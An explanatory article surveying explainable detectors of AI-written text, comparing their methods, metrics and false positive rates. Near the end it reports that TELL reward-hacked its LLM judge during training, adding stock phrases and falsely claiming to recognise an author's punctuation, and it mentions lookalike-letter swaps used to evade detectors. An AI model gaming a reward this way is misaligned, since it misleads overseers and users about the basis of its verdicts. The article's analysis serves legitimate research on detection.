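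*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains predictions with if-then rules instead of weights. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier will predict a positive review. To find a rule, the program starts with no words and adds one at a time. At each step it keeps the candidate words fixed, varies the rest of the text and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It stops when that share passes a chosen level, 95% in the original paper. The rule makes clear when it applies. Someone who saw LIME give "not" a positive weight in this review might wrongly expect the same in "not good".

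Schoenegger and colleagues give an example of such a rule for AI text: if a document contains "delve", the detector will label it machine-written in 70% of cases. The 70% describes the detector's output on altered copies of one text, not the chance that a machine wrote the document. The numbers from SHAP and LIME also concern the detector, and they would look just as convincing if the detector were wrong. Separate tests are needed to check whether they describe the detector correctly, and SHAP did best overall in Schoenegger and colleagues' tests.

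### NotAI.AI, from features to sentences

A high number beside "delve" doesn't tell the user why the word matters, an objection that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises against word-level attribution in general. One response is to attribute the score to named features of the text. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, describe a public tool that does this in four steps:

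1. It computes 22 features. Fifteen describe style and readability, such as average sentence length, the share of commas and the share of words that occur only once. Six come from "probability curvature", the measure behind Fast-DetectGPT, which compares how likely the actual words are with what a language model would expect. The last is the score of a separate neural detector.
2. XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, converts the features into a probability that the text is AI-written.
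3. TreeSHAP divides the result among the features. This is the method of Lundberg and colleagues, who used the structure of decision trees to compute exact SHAP values quickly. They could explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.
4. An LLM, Gemma 4, receives the verdict, the feature values and the strongest contributions, and puts them into plain sentences. Its instructions forbid it to present them as proof of who wrote the text.

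The user sees the strongest features on each side and can subtract some to see how much of the score they account for. The tool subtracts them from the logit, the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 88% is a logit of about 2.0, so removing a feature that contributed 1.5 leaves 0.5, or a probability of 62%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues warn that this is only arithmetic on the attributions. The tool doesn't rerun the classifier without the feature, and the result could differ if it did.

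They tested NotAI.AI on part of RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts, and report an F1 of 0.9685. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the TPR:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

About two-thirds of the test texts were AI-written, so a program that labelled everything "AI" would have had an F1 score of 0.80. NotAI.AI scored far higher, but it flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts, a false positive rate of 5.3%. The strongest detectors flag well under 1% of human texts on their benchmarks. The test also didn't hold back any LLM or type of text from training, so it can't show how well the tool works on new ones.

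Two other LLMs checked the written explanations and judged 94.5% and 98.6% of them faithful to the numbers supplied. The bigger problem is that readers can't check the two most influential features, on average, by looking at the text. These are the mean curvature and the neural detector's score. The latter is just the output of a second detector, which gave 27.6% of the human texts a score of 0.5 or higher.

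The style features are easy to check but are sometimes strange reasons for labeling a text "human" or "AI". In the LLM's instructions, an average sentence length of 20 to 27 tokens (words or pieces of words) supports "human", while shorter averages and those from 29 to 36 support "AI". A total length of 171 to 314 tokens supports "human", and one of 342 to 484 supports "AI". These ranges describe what XGBoost learned from RAID. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say that the ranges may not transfer to other texts, and they tell the LLM to follow the computed contribution when it conflicts with a range. A student could confirm that her answer is 400 tokens long and still reasonably object that its length isn't evidence that AI wrote it.

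### Models that are readable from the start

SHAP, LIME and Anchor are post-hoc methods, which compute an explanation after the verdict. The alternative is a detector simple enough to need no separate explanation. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one for written statements in the British parliament and motions in the Swedish one. Its features are single words and pairs of adjacent words, and its score is a sum:

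s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_V f_V

Each f is a feature's value in the text, each w is its weight, and α is a constant. The verdict is "AI" if s is at least 0. A weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ count how often the feature appears in the AI and human training texts. A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human texts starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors.

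The display colours each word by its weight and draws arcs for the pairs. Suvanto and colleagues stress that it shows exactly how the detector reached its score, because the detector only adds up these weights. One AI-written sentence about the government's work with its partners scored 13.6. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which human writers prefer in these texts, lowered the score to 8.8. Swapping several more words for synonyms lowered it to 2.94, which the detector still classifies as "AI". The user can therefore see that the verdict depends on many small weights, so an accused writer gains little by refuting any one of them.

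On single paragraphs, the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the British human texts and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. It did much better on complete documents. In the earliest test period, before ChatGPT, it flagged one document from each parliament, or about 0.13% and 0.03%. But its weights come from parliamentary prose and the two LLMs that supplied the AI examples, so a feature such as "United Kingdom" would be poor evidence that a geography student had used AI.

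Researchers disagree about how much accuracy detectors lose by using readable features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* says that detectors built on linguistic features generally do worse than black-box ones and do poorly on unfamiliar text. It instead applies sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate components, to a neural detector. A program labels each component with a description, and a small classifier uses the labelled components as its input. This keeps the strong performance of neural detectors, but the reader has to trust that the labels are right. By contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports strong results with 284 linguistic features across 30 LLMs and 10 kinds of text.

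### When the features change with the dataset

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, asked whether such features capture AI writing in general or only the AI texts in a particular collection. They began with 38 linguistic features, kept the 30 most useful for each of two benchmarks, and trained four standard classifiers on each. PAN-CLEF consists of essays, news and fiction, while COLING is larger and more varied, with human texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.9734 on PAN-CLEF, second on that competition's leaderboard, and 0.8025 on COLING.

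They then tested each classifier on the other benchmark:

| Trained on | Classifier | F1 on PAN-CLEF | F1 on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN-CLEF | Support vector machine | 0.9734 | 0.7659 |
| PAN-CLEF | XGBoost | 0.9694 | 0.6723 |
| PAN-CLEF | Random forest | 0.9582 | 0.7486 |
| PAN-CLEF | Logistic regression | 0.9548 | 0.7653 |
| COLING | Support vector machine | 0.7805 | 0.7679 |
| COLING | XGBoost | 0.7856 | 0.7853 |
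| COLING | Random forest | 0.7995 | 0.8025 |
| COLING | Logistic regression | 0.8284 | 0.7550 |
| *None* | *Labels every text "AI"* | *0.78* | *0.77* |

*The last row follows from the share of AI texts in each test set.*

Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on PAN-CLEF do much worse on COLING, while those trained on COLING transfer fairly well. The last row makes the second conclusion doubtful. Most of the transfer scores in either direction are close to what a program would get by calling every text AI, and the COLING classifiers are not much better on their own benchmark. In a breakdown of 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74%. Its F1 is still 0.80 because most of the texts are AI-written and it catches nearly all of those.

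The results on newer LLMs need the same caution because the test contained no human texts, so a classifier that flags almost everything would miss few texts. The best PAN-CLEF classifier missed 23.3% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 3.4% of the GPT-5.2 texts, 3.5% of the DeepSeek texts and 18.4% of the Gemini texts.

Pudasaini and colleagues computed SHAP values to see which features the classifiers relied on. The dominant feature on PAN-CLEF was the diversity of parts of speech. The top two on COLING were the number of paragraphs and how much a text shrinks when compressed. The researchers argue that a detector of AI authorship as such would rely on the same features everywhere. That doesn't quite follow, since related features can stand in for each other and the two benchmarks contain different kinds of writing.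 Part-of-speech diversity averages about 2.3 on PAN-CLEF and 12 on COLING. The paper defines this diversity as an entropy, and an entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different parts of speech, so the calculation probably differed between the benchmarks. That could explain some of the failure to transfer.

The paragraph count is more convincing evidence for their view. Human texts that the COLING classifier labeled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs. The human texts it wrongly flagged and the AI texts it caught both had a median of one. The classifier had apparently learned to treat a single block of text as a sign of AI, so the verdict on an essay could change if its line breaks are lost when someone pastes it into a detector.

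However, one result shows that the features do carry some information from one collection to another. On a third collection, Ghostbuster, the best single PAN-CLEF classifier averaged an F1 of only 0.64, but all four combined reached 0.946, well above the roughly 0.80 from labelling everything AI. This fits with the good results of *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, since a classifier can combine many unreliable features into a fairly reliable score. But a user who sees only the top few features doesn't see the others that made the score reliable.

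### "Low vocabulary diversity" as a reason

Suppose a detector flags a student's essay and gives "low vocabulary diversity" as the main reason. A common measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. An essay of 600 words that uses 294 different ones has a ratio of 0.49. The professor can check this with a simple count, so the claim is human-checkable. What it suggests about authorship depends on which texts she compares the essay with, as Pudasaini and colleagues' averages show:

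| Collection | Human average | AI average | Lower diversity is more typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN-CLEF | 0.555 | 0.590 | Human texts |
| COLING | 0.626 | 0.608 | AI texts |
| Ghostbuster | 0.494 | 0.494 | Neither |

NotAI.AI's guidance matches the first row, treating a ratio above about 0.56 as support for "AI". In one task in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a replication study, higher diversity also tended to push the classifier towards "AI". The study concludes that vocabulary diversity is not a universal marker of machine text. One detector could therefore count an essay's low vocabulary diversity as evidence of AI while another counts it as evidence of human writing, even though both correctly report how they reached their scores.

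Length also affects the ratio, which falls as a text gets longer because each repeat of a word like "the" adds to the total word count but not to the number of different words. In PAN-CLEF, the AI texts averaged 575 words and the human texts 695, which may account for some of the AI texts' higher diversity. The narrower vocabulary of many second-language writers can also lower the ratio. To weigh the finding, the professor would need to know how often human and AI essays of the same kind and length have a ratio this low.

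## Evidence from similar passages and regenerated text

Some detectors show the user other texts as evidence, to compare with the one being checked. ExaGPT, by Koike and colleagues, finds similar phrases in a collection of texts of known origin. DNA-GPT, IPAD and a tool from GPTZero use an LLM to write new text, then look for similarities to the user's text.

### From similar phrases to a verdict

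ExaGPT keeps a store of human and LLM texts in equal numbers. It takes every span of 1 to 20 tokens in the user's text and finds the 10 most similar spans of the same length in the store. To measure similarity, it uses the language model BERT to turn each span into a list of numbers, and then compares the lists. Each span x of n tokens gets three scores:

- Length: L(x) = n
- Reliability: R(x) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀) / 10, where each c is one neighbour's similarity to x
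- Prediction: P(x) = (number of neighbours from LLM texts) / 10

These spans overlap, so ExaGPT next divides the text into spans that don't. It prefers long spans with close neighbours, and looks for the division with the highest average of

α × L + (1 − α) × R

after putting L and R on a common scale. Koike and colleagues set α, which lies between 0 and 1, to the value that gave the best detection on a separate set of texts. A text of 100 tokens has more than 10²⁹ possible divisions, far too many to try. ExaGPT therefore uses dynamic programming: it moves through the text one token at a time, records the best division it has found up to that point, and builds later divisions out of the recorded ones. The prediction score plays no part in this, so ExaGPT doesn't pick spans because they look human or AI.

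The verdict comes from the mean prediction score of the H chosen spans:

P_overall = [P(t₁) + P(t₂) + … + P(t_H)] / H

The verdict is "AI" if the mean of the spans' prediction scores exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.65 and a text has three spans with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.70 and the verdict is "AI". The display colours a span blue if its score is above 0.5, red if below and green if exactly 0.5. In this example, the user would see blue, red and blue, and could point at any span to read its ten neighbours, with their similarity and origin.

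The mean doesn't account for span length. If these three spans were 3, 18 and 4 tokens long, 18 of the 25 tokens would be red and the verdict would still be "AI". Weighting the scores by length would give 0.52 and reverse the verdict. A user who judges by the amount of each colour could therefore reach the opposite verdict from the detector's.

In one of Koike and colleagues' examples, the span describes a 1993 novel that "tells the story of a young Jewish slave". One neighbour describes a novel that "revolves around the story of a young woman". Nearly all the neighbours came from LLM texts, with similarities of about 0.9. Such neighbours are direct evidence of whether a phrase is more common in AI writing than in human writing, which a SHAP value can't show. Since the store is half human and half LLM text, nine LLM neighbours out of ten suggest that such phrases are about nine times as common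 in its LLM texts as in its human texts.

Ten neighbours are a small sample, though. Even if a kind of phrase were equally common in both halves of the store, eight or more of its ten neighbours would come from LLM texts about 5% of the time. A text with 40 spans would have about two such spans by chance. The prediction score also gives a distant neighbour as much weight as a close one, so users need to look at the similarities too. Koike and colleagues compared 1,000 correct verdicts with 1,000 wrong ones and found that the long spans behind the correct verdicts tended to have higher reliability scores.

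### ExaGPT's results on older LLMs

Koike and colleagues tested ExaGPT on Wikipedia articles, Reddit answers, WikiHow guides and arXiv abstracts, using ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model Dolly-v2 as generators. For each of the twelve combinations of text type and generator, the store held 2,000 pairs of human and LLM texts, and the test used 500 other pairs.

| Generator | AUROC | Accuracy at 1% FPR | AI texts caught | Best rival's accuracy at 1% FPR |
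|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.992 | 92.7% | 86% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.990 | 92.3% | 86% | 89.8% |
| Dolly-v2 | 0.904 | 70.8% | 43% | 67.5% |

*Averages over the four kinds of text. The share of AI texts caught follows from the accuracy if ExaGPT flagged exactly 1% of the human texts.*

In each row, the best detector after ExaGPT is a classifier that uses GLTR's word ranks. ExaGPT scores 2.5 to 8.3 points higher. The paper's abstract gives a much larger margin of 37 points, which matches the gap between ExaGPT and DNA-GPT on GPT-4's texts.

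Another rival, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, has an average AUROC that rounds to 100.0% for all three generators, but its average accuracy at a 1% FPR is only 66% to 75%. With an AUROC that high, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of at least 97%, so the low accuracy probably comes from where the threshold was set rather than from difficulty telling the texts apart.

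On Wikipedia articles generated by Dolly-v2, ExaGPT's accuracy was 63.8%, which means it caught only about 29% of them. The RoBERTa classifier ranked the same texts almost perfectly, so they do differ from human ones, but ExaGPT's comparison of short phrases picks up little of the difference.

All three generators are several years old, and how well ExaGPT would detect current LLMs depends on how closely they resemble the LLMs whose text it stores. With a store of ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 on GPT-4's abstracts but only 0.632 on Dolly's. The kind of text also matters. A store of Wikipedia articles gave an AUROC of 0.541 on WikiHow guides, barely better than guessing. A store of the same size that mixed all four kinds of text averaged 0.959.

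ExaGPT's operators can add texts from new LLMs without retraining a classifier, and they may not need many. On ChatGPT's WikiHow guides, 500 pairs worked almost as well as 2,000. Searching the 36 million spans in the 2,000 pairs took 14.6 seconds and 162 GB of graphics memory. Using 500 pairs and a faster, approximate search reduced this to 1.2 seconds and 20 GB, but lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.978.

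### Cutting a text and having an LLM continue it

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, get their comparison texts from the LLM they suspect. They observe that an LLM tends to continue the same opening in much the same words each time, while people's continuations vary more. Their detector works in three steps:

1. It cuts the text, often halfway through.
2. It gives the first part to the LLM, with the original prompt if the user has it, and collects 10 or 20 continuations.
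3. It looks for runs of 4 to 25 words that the continuations share with the real second part.

The score for K continuations is

(1/K) Σₖ Σₙ n log n × (n-word runs that Yₖ shares with Y₀) / (|Yₖ| × n-word runs in Y₀)

where Y₀ is the real second part, Yₖ is a continuation, |Yₖ| is its length, and n goes from 4 to 25. The factor n log n favours long runs, so one of 20 words has about 11 times the weight of one of four words. The shared runs are also the evidence that the user sees.

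In their example, Yang and colleagues cut off an answer about racial disparities in breast cancer mortality in the middle of the word "smaller-scale". Three of the 20 continuations shared long passages with the original text, including the words "neighborhoods or regions may reveal disparities that are not apparent". This is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the other 17 had no overlap of that size, so someone who generated only one continuation would probably have found much less.

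In Yang and colleagues' own tests, detection rates depended heavily on the kind of text. At a false positive rate of 1%, one version of DNA-GPT detected 91% of GPT-4's answers to Reddit questions but only 30% of GPT-4's news articles. Without the original prompts, it detected 84.5% of the answers and 12% of the articles.

DNA-GPT did poorly in later tests. Koike and colleagues measured an average AUROC of only 0.573 on GPT-4's texts, even though they supplied the original prompts. In Creo and Ranganath's comparison of 16 detectors, DNA-GPT had an AUROC of 0.581 and caught no AI texts at a 1% FPR, but their test set mixed texts from many LLMs, and DNA-GPT is meant for text from a known one. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that DNA-GPT worked poorly unless the LLM chose its words from a narrow range of likely ones. This makes sense, because the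 more randomly an LLM picks its words, the less any two continuations will agree. The paper also suggests that its own tests were too far from DNA-GPT's intended setup.

Memorisation is a worse problem because it can produce convincing evidence against a human writer. Yang and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the openings of 100 Wikipedia passages, and in 13 cases its output matched the original for three consecutive sentences. A user who checked one of those human-written originals with DNA-GPT would see long, word-for-word overlaps. At a 1% false positive rate on Wikipedia text, one version of DNA-GPT detected only 0.33% of GPT-4's passages.

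### Guessing the prompt

Since teachers rarely know what prompt a student might have typed, Yang and colleagues also tried to recover it. They asked GPT-3.5 to guess the question behind 20 Reddit answers, and 14 of its guesses were very similar to the real questions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *IPAD*, built a whole detector around such guesses. It has three parts:

1. A "prompt inverter", a language model trained on 45,400 pairs of texts and prompts, guesses a prompt that could have produced the text.
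2. ChatGPT responds to that prompt, which gives a regenerated text.
3. A "distinguisher", another trained model, answers yes (AI) or no (human).

There are two versions of the distinguisher. The prompt version judges whether an LLM could have produced the text from the guessed prompt, so it doesn't need the second step. The regeneration version compares the text with the regenerated one, and its users can see the guessed prompt, the regenerated text and the verdict. Chen and colleagues trained both versions on essays alone, and then tested them on essays and on other kinds of text:

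| Test | Prompt version | Regeneration version |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT essays caught | 99.8% | 100% |
| ChatGPT essays caught after paraphrasing | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| AUROC on arXiv abstracts | 0.845 | 0.986 |
| AUROC on news | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| AUROC on stories | 0.992 | 0.958 |
| AUROC on reviews | 0.985 | 0.893 |

These are good results, particularly on kinds of text that the distinguishers had never seen. But the essay figures vary. In a test with GPT-3.5's essays, the regeneration version wrongly flagged 3.0% of the student essays, ten times the rate in the table. The AUROCs are also calculated in an unusual way. IPAD outputs only yes or no, and Chen and colleagues' formula multiplies the share of human texts that IPAD labels correctly by the share of AI texts that it labels correctly. An AUROC of 0.893 on reviews could therefore mean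 a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 10.7%.

### A prompt that also fits human text

Creo and Ranganath, whose own detector TELL writes out its reasons, object that IPAD may mislead its users. IPAD can also find a plausible prompt for text written by a human, and seeing that prompt may prime users to believe whatever verdict comes with it.

The first half of this objection is almost certainly right for student essays, because each one answers an assigned question and so always has a prompt that fits it. Chen and colleagues compared the inverter's guesses with the original essay questions, using a similarity scale on which 1 is a perfect match. The guesses averaged 0.69 for LLM essays and 0.57 for human ones, but a teacher looking at one essay has no way to notice that difference.

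IPAD deals well with human writing that fits a guessed prompt, at least in its verdict. Half of the distinguisher's training examples were student essays, each paired with a guessed prompt or a regenerated text and labeled "no". The distinguisher therefore had to learn that a fitting prompt isn't enough to call a text AI-generated, and its low error rate on essays suggests that it did.

Chen and colleagues also tried comparing texts and regenerated texts with a standard similarity measure. Even at the threshold that worked best overall, it wrongly flagged 38.8% of the human texts. When they asked ChatGPT to judge instead, it wrongly flagged 66.8% with one instruction and 87.5% with another. Human essays evidently look a lot like what an LLM would write on the same question, and only the trained distinguisher could reliably tell them apart. But the distinguisher gives no reasons, so users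 must compare the texts without its training. The ten participants in Chen and colleagues' user study liked seeing the prompts, but users may well make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

It would help to show users the guessed prompts and regenerated texts for a few human essays on the same question. They could then see how close a match to expect when no AI was involved.

A guessed prompt can't show what the student typed, either. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct prompts and found that it could produce different prompts for one response, all of which led the LLM to respond similarly. EchoPrompt, the detector that Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) present in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, replaces the guessed prompt with a fixed sentence telling an LLM that it wrote the text as an AI assistant. It then compares the text's likelihood under that assumption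 with its likelihood under an earlier version of the LLM that hasn't learned to follow instructions. EchoPrompt caught an average of 81.9% of AI texts at a 1% FPR, but it gives users only a score.

### GPTZero's comparison tool

GPTZero offers a commercial version of the same idea, which Goldfarb describes on the company's website in *Inside Our New 'Compare with AI Text' Tool*. Some users were already pasting their text into ChatGPT, asking for something similar and comparing the two line by line. The tool automates this. The user writes a prompt or has the tool generate one, such as a request for a 500-word essay about the construction of the CN Tower. ChatGPT's response then appears beside the user's text, with similar passages highlighted and numbered in pairs. Passages can match even if they differ by a few words.

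Goldfarb says these matches don't explain GPTZero's verdict. The tool works independently of the company's detector and provides a "separate, external indication of AI usage". It may find no matches in a text the detector labels AI, or several in one labeled human. For instance, ChatGPT will reproduce the Declaration of Independence on request, matching the original perfectly. The matches also vary between runs because ChatGPT writes a slightly different text each time.

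Goldfarb says AI texts generally produce significantly more matches than human ones, but the only figure he gives is that his own article had none. Without typical numbers for each kind of text, a user who gets seven matches can't tell whether that is a lot.

### Phrases that anyone would write

Goldfarb's screenshot of an essay about the Gulf Stream and Europe's climate shows "the eastern coast of the United States" highlighted as one of the matches. ChatGPT wrote both of the texts being compared, but a student writing about the Gulf Stream would probably use the phrase too. Any two texts on the same topic will share names, technical terms and stock expressions, so a match on these is almost no evidence of who wrote them.

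The detectors deal with common phrases in different ways. ExaGPT searches both human and LLM texts, so a common phrase should have neighbours in both. EchoPrompt subtracts the earlier model's result because, as Bao and colleagues note, common phrases and fluent writing raise the likelihood of any text. DNA-GPT ignores runs of fewer than four words and gives long ones more weight, which helps with stock expressions but not with memorised passages. Goldfarb doesn't mention GPTZero's tool making any correction for common phrases.

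ExaGPT's correction works only if the human half of its store contains writing similar to the text being checked. If the store has no human lab reports, the closest matches for the standard phrases in a student's lab report may be LLM texts, and ExaGPT would then mark those phrases blue.

A teacher using GPTZero's tool could make her own rough correction by running essays on the same question from before ChatGPT's release against the same prompt and counting the matches in each. The matches in a new essay deserve attention if there are far more of them than in the old essays, say fifteen against an average of one, but they are worthless as evidence if there are seven against an average of six. Even a large difference could have another explanation, since a student who had read more widely than the others might also use more of the topic's standard phrases.

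A lack of matches also proves little. The student may have used a different LLM or a more detailed prompt than the tool did. Geng and Poibeau point out that an LLM can write different texts for the same task when the prompt changes.

### Why a match is not a source

Koike and colleagues argue that people naturally judge where a text came from by looking for similar passages, and they cite research on plagiarism in support. In a plagiarism case, however, a match leads to a source, such as a published article or another student's essay. Anyone can open the source, confirm that it is older and compare the two. If 200 words are identical and the student didn't cite the source, the main question left is whether both writers copied from a third. Readers don't need to know the error rate of the software that found the match, because they can judge the match from the two documents.

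A match with AI text shows that the student's essay resembles it, which is weak evidence if human essays often do too. The match doesn't identify a source she could have copied, because she almost certainly never saw the texts in ExaGPT's store, and DNA-GPT, IPAD and GPTZero's tool generate theirs after she has handed in her essay.

A record of what LLMs have written would be the closest equivalent to the source in a plagiarism case. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) mentions a proposal to store generated texts in a database and search it for texts with a similar meaning. If an LLM's provider did this, a long match could identify a particular output and its date. A matching output from the night before the deadline would be much stronger evidence than any resemblance, unless the LLM was reciting a well-known text. But the provider would have to keep its users' texts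 and let schools search them, and the database would miss text from LLMs that students can run on their own computers.

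## Detectors that mark passages and write out their reasons

Some detectors write out why a phrase points to AI, whereas readers given only similar passages or word scores have to work out the reason themselves. TELL and READER, both from May 2026, are language models that researchers trained to write these explanations. By the end of that year, the strongest general-purpose models could do the same without special training, given a carefully structured prompt.

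### How TELL annotates a text

Creo and Ranganath built TELL by further training GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. TELL copies out the whole text it receives and marks each passage it treats as a sign of authorship. To each marked passage it adds a type ("AI" or "human"), a reason and a score from 0 to 1, in that order. At the end it writes a verdict on the whole text, also with a reason and a score.

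The README for the released code, *TELL*, gives this annotation for the passage about NFS and its two servers:

| Marked passage | Type | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acting as both the server and the other as the client" | AI | 0.82 | A "clear contradiction": the model "mixed up the architecture while trying to summarize it" |

A reader can confirm the contradiction, but not that a confused model caused it.

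TELL rated the whole text 86% AI, and it isn't clear how that figure relates to the 0.82. The README describes the verdict as an aggregate of the judgments on individual passages, but the paper gives no formula for this, and its prompt has the model write the verdict separately.

Creo and Ranganath publish twelve more examples. In one, someone had replaced letters in an AI-written abstract with lookalikes from other alphabets, a trick for evading detectors. Pangram's online version rated the abstract 100% human, while TELL marked the swapped letters. The swaps are excellent evidence because anyone can confirm them, and they suggest an attempt to hide something, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

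In another example, a true observation led to a bad inference. An AI-written paragraph about France names Berlin as the capital and Aldi as a French supermarket. TELL marked "Aldi" as a sign of AI with a score of 0.88, its highest in the paragraph. Its written reason was that Aldi is German and such an error is "a strong AI tell". But Creo and Ranganath had planted the Aldi error themselves as a joke.

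TELL labelled all twelve texts correctly and Pangram labelled seven. But Creo and Ranganath chose the examples to show the value of explanations, so these counts are weak evidence of accuracy.

### Learning the format from examples

Creo and Ranganath knew of no collection of texts with marked passages and reasons for marking them, so they had LLMs create one. For 2,000 examples, GPT-5.5 received a human text and an AI-edited version of it, then annotated one of the two. It was told which was which, but had to write as if it had seen only the text it was annotating. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 produced another 316 examples by turning human experts' comments on 100 texts into marked passages. The total is about 2,300, but an appendix lists 1,440 training examples without explaining the difference.

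GPT-5.5's instructions required between 20% and 40% of the annotations to support the wrong label, to keep the result "nuanced and credible". A few "human" annotations under an "AI" verdict may therefore reflect this quota rather than a close case. The instructions also required the reasons to sound like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "I guess" and "maybe". When TELL writes "I think this is AI", the "I think" is a habit of style and not a measure of doubt.

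In this stage, the model learned the format but little about detection. Its AUROC was 0.638, and it caught no AI texts at a 1% false positive rate.

### Learning from rewards

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. TELL's version is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. The model annotates the same text several times, each attempt earns a reward, and training compares each reward with the others:

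advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four attempts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.4, −0.7 and −1.1. Training then makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the other attempts less likely.

When every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. To deal with this, Creo and Ranganath drew more texts from the kinds of writing on which rewards varied most, and in some attempts they gave the model the correct label as a hint. Without hints, a model that was confidently wrong about a text might never produce a correct attempt to learn from. But the hints also trained TELL to write reasons for a label it already had, which is one reason to test whether its explanations determine its verdicts.

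The texts came from a pool of 9.2 million in ten public collections. Creo and Ranganath sampled in proportion to the square root of each group's size, so that the largest collection, with 7.7 million texts, wouldn't dominate.

### A separate reward for each part

*CoRT*, a paper on a related training method, describes how GRPO usually computes one advantage for a whole output and applies it to every token. That would work badly for TELL, because penalizing a poor reason would also make the model less likely to copy the text correctly. In early experiments, Creo and Ranganath gave no reward to any attempt with a formatting error, even a missing comma, and the training collapsed.

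They therefore reward each part of the output separately. Most of the rewards depend on c, a credibility rating from 0 to 1 that another LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, gives to each reason:

- **Copied text:** no reward or penalty.
- **Markers around passages:** a small fixed reward.
- **Reason:** c, multiplied by a factor that depends on length and repetition.
- **Score:** 1 − |s − c|, where s is the score that TELL wrote.
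- **Type:** c if the type matches the text's true label, and 1 − c if it doesn't.

The rule for mismatched types contradicts Creo and Ranganath's description of it. They write that a credible reason for the wrong label receives only a small penalty, while an unconvincing one receives the strongest negative signal. The formula does the reverse. Here are three possible annotations of the NFS passage, which an LLM wrote:

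| Type | Reason | Score s | Credibility c | Reward for reason | Reward for score | Reward for type, as printed | Reward for type, using c − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The sentence contradicts itself | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Human | It uses technical words | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Human | Students often confuse clients and servers | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

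*The credibility ratings and both "human" annotations are invented. The rewards for reasons assume a length and repetition factor of 1.*

Under the printed rule, the weak remark about technical words scores 0.70 for its type. This is above the column's average of 0.57, so GRPO would make the model more likely to choose "human" with a reason like this. The last column replaces the printed 1 − c with c − 1, which fits the description exactly. The two expressions differ only in sign, so an error in the paper seems the most likely explanation.

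The README lists the file that computes the rewards but doesn't state the rule, so it doesn't show which version Creo and Ranganath used. TELL's results don't show this either, because both versions give the correct type a higher reward than the wrong one whenever c is above 0.5.

### What the LLM judge rewards

Under the judge's instructions, a reason is credible if it identifies a specific cause that would lead an AI or a person to write exactly those words. In the sample ratings, calling something a "classic AI phrase" earns 0, and treating British spelling as a sign of AI earns 0.20. Treating a typo as a sign of a human, because AI training discourages typos, earns 0.95.

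These instructions usefully discourage vague reasons. But the judge is given only the annotated text, with no data on how often a feature appears in human or AI writing, so its rating measures how convincing a reason seems to an LLM. TELL is trained to match its scores to that rating, so the 0.82 beside the NFS passage is essentially a prediction of the rating. A user could easily mistake the 0.82 for an 82% chance that AI wrote the passage.

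The instructions also tell the judge to prefer reasons that sound like a human reviewer over polished ones. In one of their examples, an explanation gets a higher rating partly because it is "a bit chatty".

During training, the model learned to raise its ratings without giving better reasons, a problem known as reward hacking. It began to end its "AI" reasons with "this is a very common strong AI sign", and the judge rated them higher. It also falsely claimed to recognise an author's punctuation from other texts. Creo and Ranganath then told the judge to ignore claims nobody could verify. Even so, "very common" is among the most frequent phrases in the 16,651 annotations that the finished detector wrote on the test texts. The phrase may sometimes be accurate, but TELL hasn't counted how often any sign occurs, and a user with one essay can't check.

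### TELL's accuracy

Creo and Ranganath tested TELL and 15 other detectors on 5,000 texts, half human and half AI. These five had the highest AUROCs:

| Detector | AUROC | AI texts caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| TELL | 0.927 | 63.8% |
| MAGE | 0.913 | 4.2% |
| Pangram-EditLens | 0.911 | 58.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.861 | 59.0% |
| ArguGPT | 0.828 | 43.3% |

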